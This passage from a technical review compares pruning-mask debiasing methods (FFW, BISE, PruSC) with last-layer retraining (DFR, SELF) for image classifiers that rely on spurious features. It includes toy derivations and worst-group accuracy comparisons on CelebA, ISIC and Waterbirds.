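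Inspection can also serve as a check after a mask search. Nahon and colleagues show Grad-CAM results for one Biased MNIST image at ρ = 0.997. Grad-CAM highlights the regions that most influence a prediction. The highlighted area lies around the digit before pruning and on the digit afterwards. A single image is weak evidence, but the change is consistent with the accuracies.

Nahon and colleagues, De Moura Matos and colleagues, and Le and colleagues don't report comparisons with pruning units flagged by dissection, so their results don't show whether it does better or worse than a learned mask on the same data. The experiment that compared BISE's ranking of filters with random and magnitude-based pruning could easily be extended by also ranking filters by their overlap with the background colours. This would compare inspection with a learned mask at equal sparsity, and nobody would have to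 label the concepts by hand because the experimenter chooses the colours.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a small, group-balanced set, is a more direct rival to FFW because it uses the same kind of data. If $z_j$ is the encoder's output for sample $j$, DFR chooses a weight matrix $V$ and a vector $a$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(V z_j + a,\; y_j),$$

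where $\ell$ is the classification loss. The network sizes that De Moura Matos and colleagues list imply that this layer has 1,026 parameters in the ResNet-18 for CelebA and 5,130 in the one for Corrupted-CIFAR10. DFR therefore trains about as many values as BISE, which has 3,840 switches in either network. It is also cheap, because the encoder has to process each image only once. FFW's search has to run the whole network at every step and took 3 hours and 20 minutes on Biased MNIST with one A100 graphics processor.

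DFR can combine features in ways that a mask can't. Let $s$ be +1 or −1 depending on a digit's shape, and $c$ be +1 or −1 depending on its background colour. Suppose the last layer receives two values, $u_1 = s + 2c$ and $u_2 = s - 2c$, and ordinary training produces the score $4u_1 + u_2 = 5s + 6c$. The sign of this score always follows the colour. Keeping only $u_1$ gives $4s + 8c$, which also follows the colour, and keeping only $u_2$ gives $s - 2c$, which follows the opposite of the colour, so no mask over the two values helps. DFR's new last layer can give both values a weight of 1, which makes the score $2s$, and this is always right.

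But DFR can't recover information that the encoder has lost. Suppose the only unit that detects a pen stroke outputs $\max(0, s' - r)$, where $s'$ is 1 if the stroke is present and $r$ is 1 if the background is red. On red backgrounds the output is zero whether or not there is a stroke, so no final layer can distinguish the two cases. A mask that removes the connection from $r$ makes the unit respond to strokes on any background. Corrupted-CIFAR10 may be such a case, since FFW concentrates its pruning there in the first few layers, before the network has finished recognising objects.

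As with FFW, the amount of balanced data available for DFR depends on the rarest group. In Waterbirds, only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so four equal groups could contain at most 224 images. New images would be better, because the encoder may have memorised the rare training images. Espinosa Zarlenga et al. tabulate the requirements of various debiasing methods and list DFR as needing group labels in both training and validation. They count two sensitive settings for DFR beyond those of ordinary training, compared with four for GroupDRO.

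In Le and colleagues' comparison, DFR, DCWP and PruSC all started from the same vanilla models. DFR's worst-group accuracy ranged from 77.7% to 91.5% across the three datasets, 15 to 33 points higher than DCWP's, though DCWP had no group labels. PruSC's worst-group accuracy was 1.4 points higher than DFR's on CelebA, but 2.6 points lower on ISIC and 9 points lower on Waterbirds.

Their DFR-class variant, which uses PruSC's cluster-based subset, makes two narrower comparisons possible, shown here as differences in worst-group accuracy.

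| Comparison | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last layer only: group-balanced data instead of the cluster-based subset | +20.6 | +28.9 | +16.0 |
| Cluster-based subset: mask and finetuning instead of the last layer only | +22.0 | +26.3 | +7.0 |

Group labels add 16 to 29 points when only the last layer changes. Pruning and finetuning the network without group labels makes up the whole difference on CelebA, nearly all of it on ISIC, and less than half of it on Waterbirds. The ISIC difference also reflects the artificial images of malignant lesions with patches that Le and colleagues added for DFR.

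These values depend on the network. In Le and colleagues' ablation with the smaller ResNet-18, retraining just the last layer on the cluster-based subset of CelebA gave 79.5%, almost 12 points more than DFR-class achieved with ResNet-50. Masking and finetuning outperformed last-layer retraining by only about ten points in that ablation.

Last-layer retraining can also work with fewer labels. SELF, another method in Le and colleagues' comparison, picks a small held-out set of samples on which the trained network and an early-stopped version of it disagree, and finetunes the last layer on those. The held-out set needs no group labels, but choosing the method's settings requires them. In its own paper, SELF reaches 83.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 93.0% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figure is over ten points higher than PruSC's, although the vanilla models differ and PruSC doesn't use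 group labels to choose its settings.

None of these experiments compares DFR with a mask learned from the same balanced data and applied without finetuning. PruSC and DCWP both finetune the weights that survive pruning, and the comparisons for FFW and BISE leave out DFR. FFW's 52.02% on Corrupted-CIFAR10 therefore can't be compared with the result of retraining the final layer on the same balanced images. De Moura Matos and colleagues had almost everything they needed for this test on Biased MNIST. They trained new heads on the frozen encoders, using balanced images, to predict the background colour. Training the same heads to predict the digit would have been last-layer retraining.
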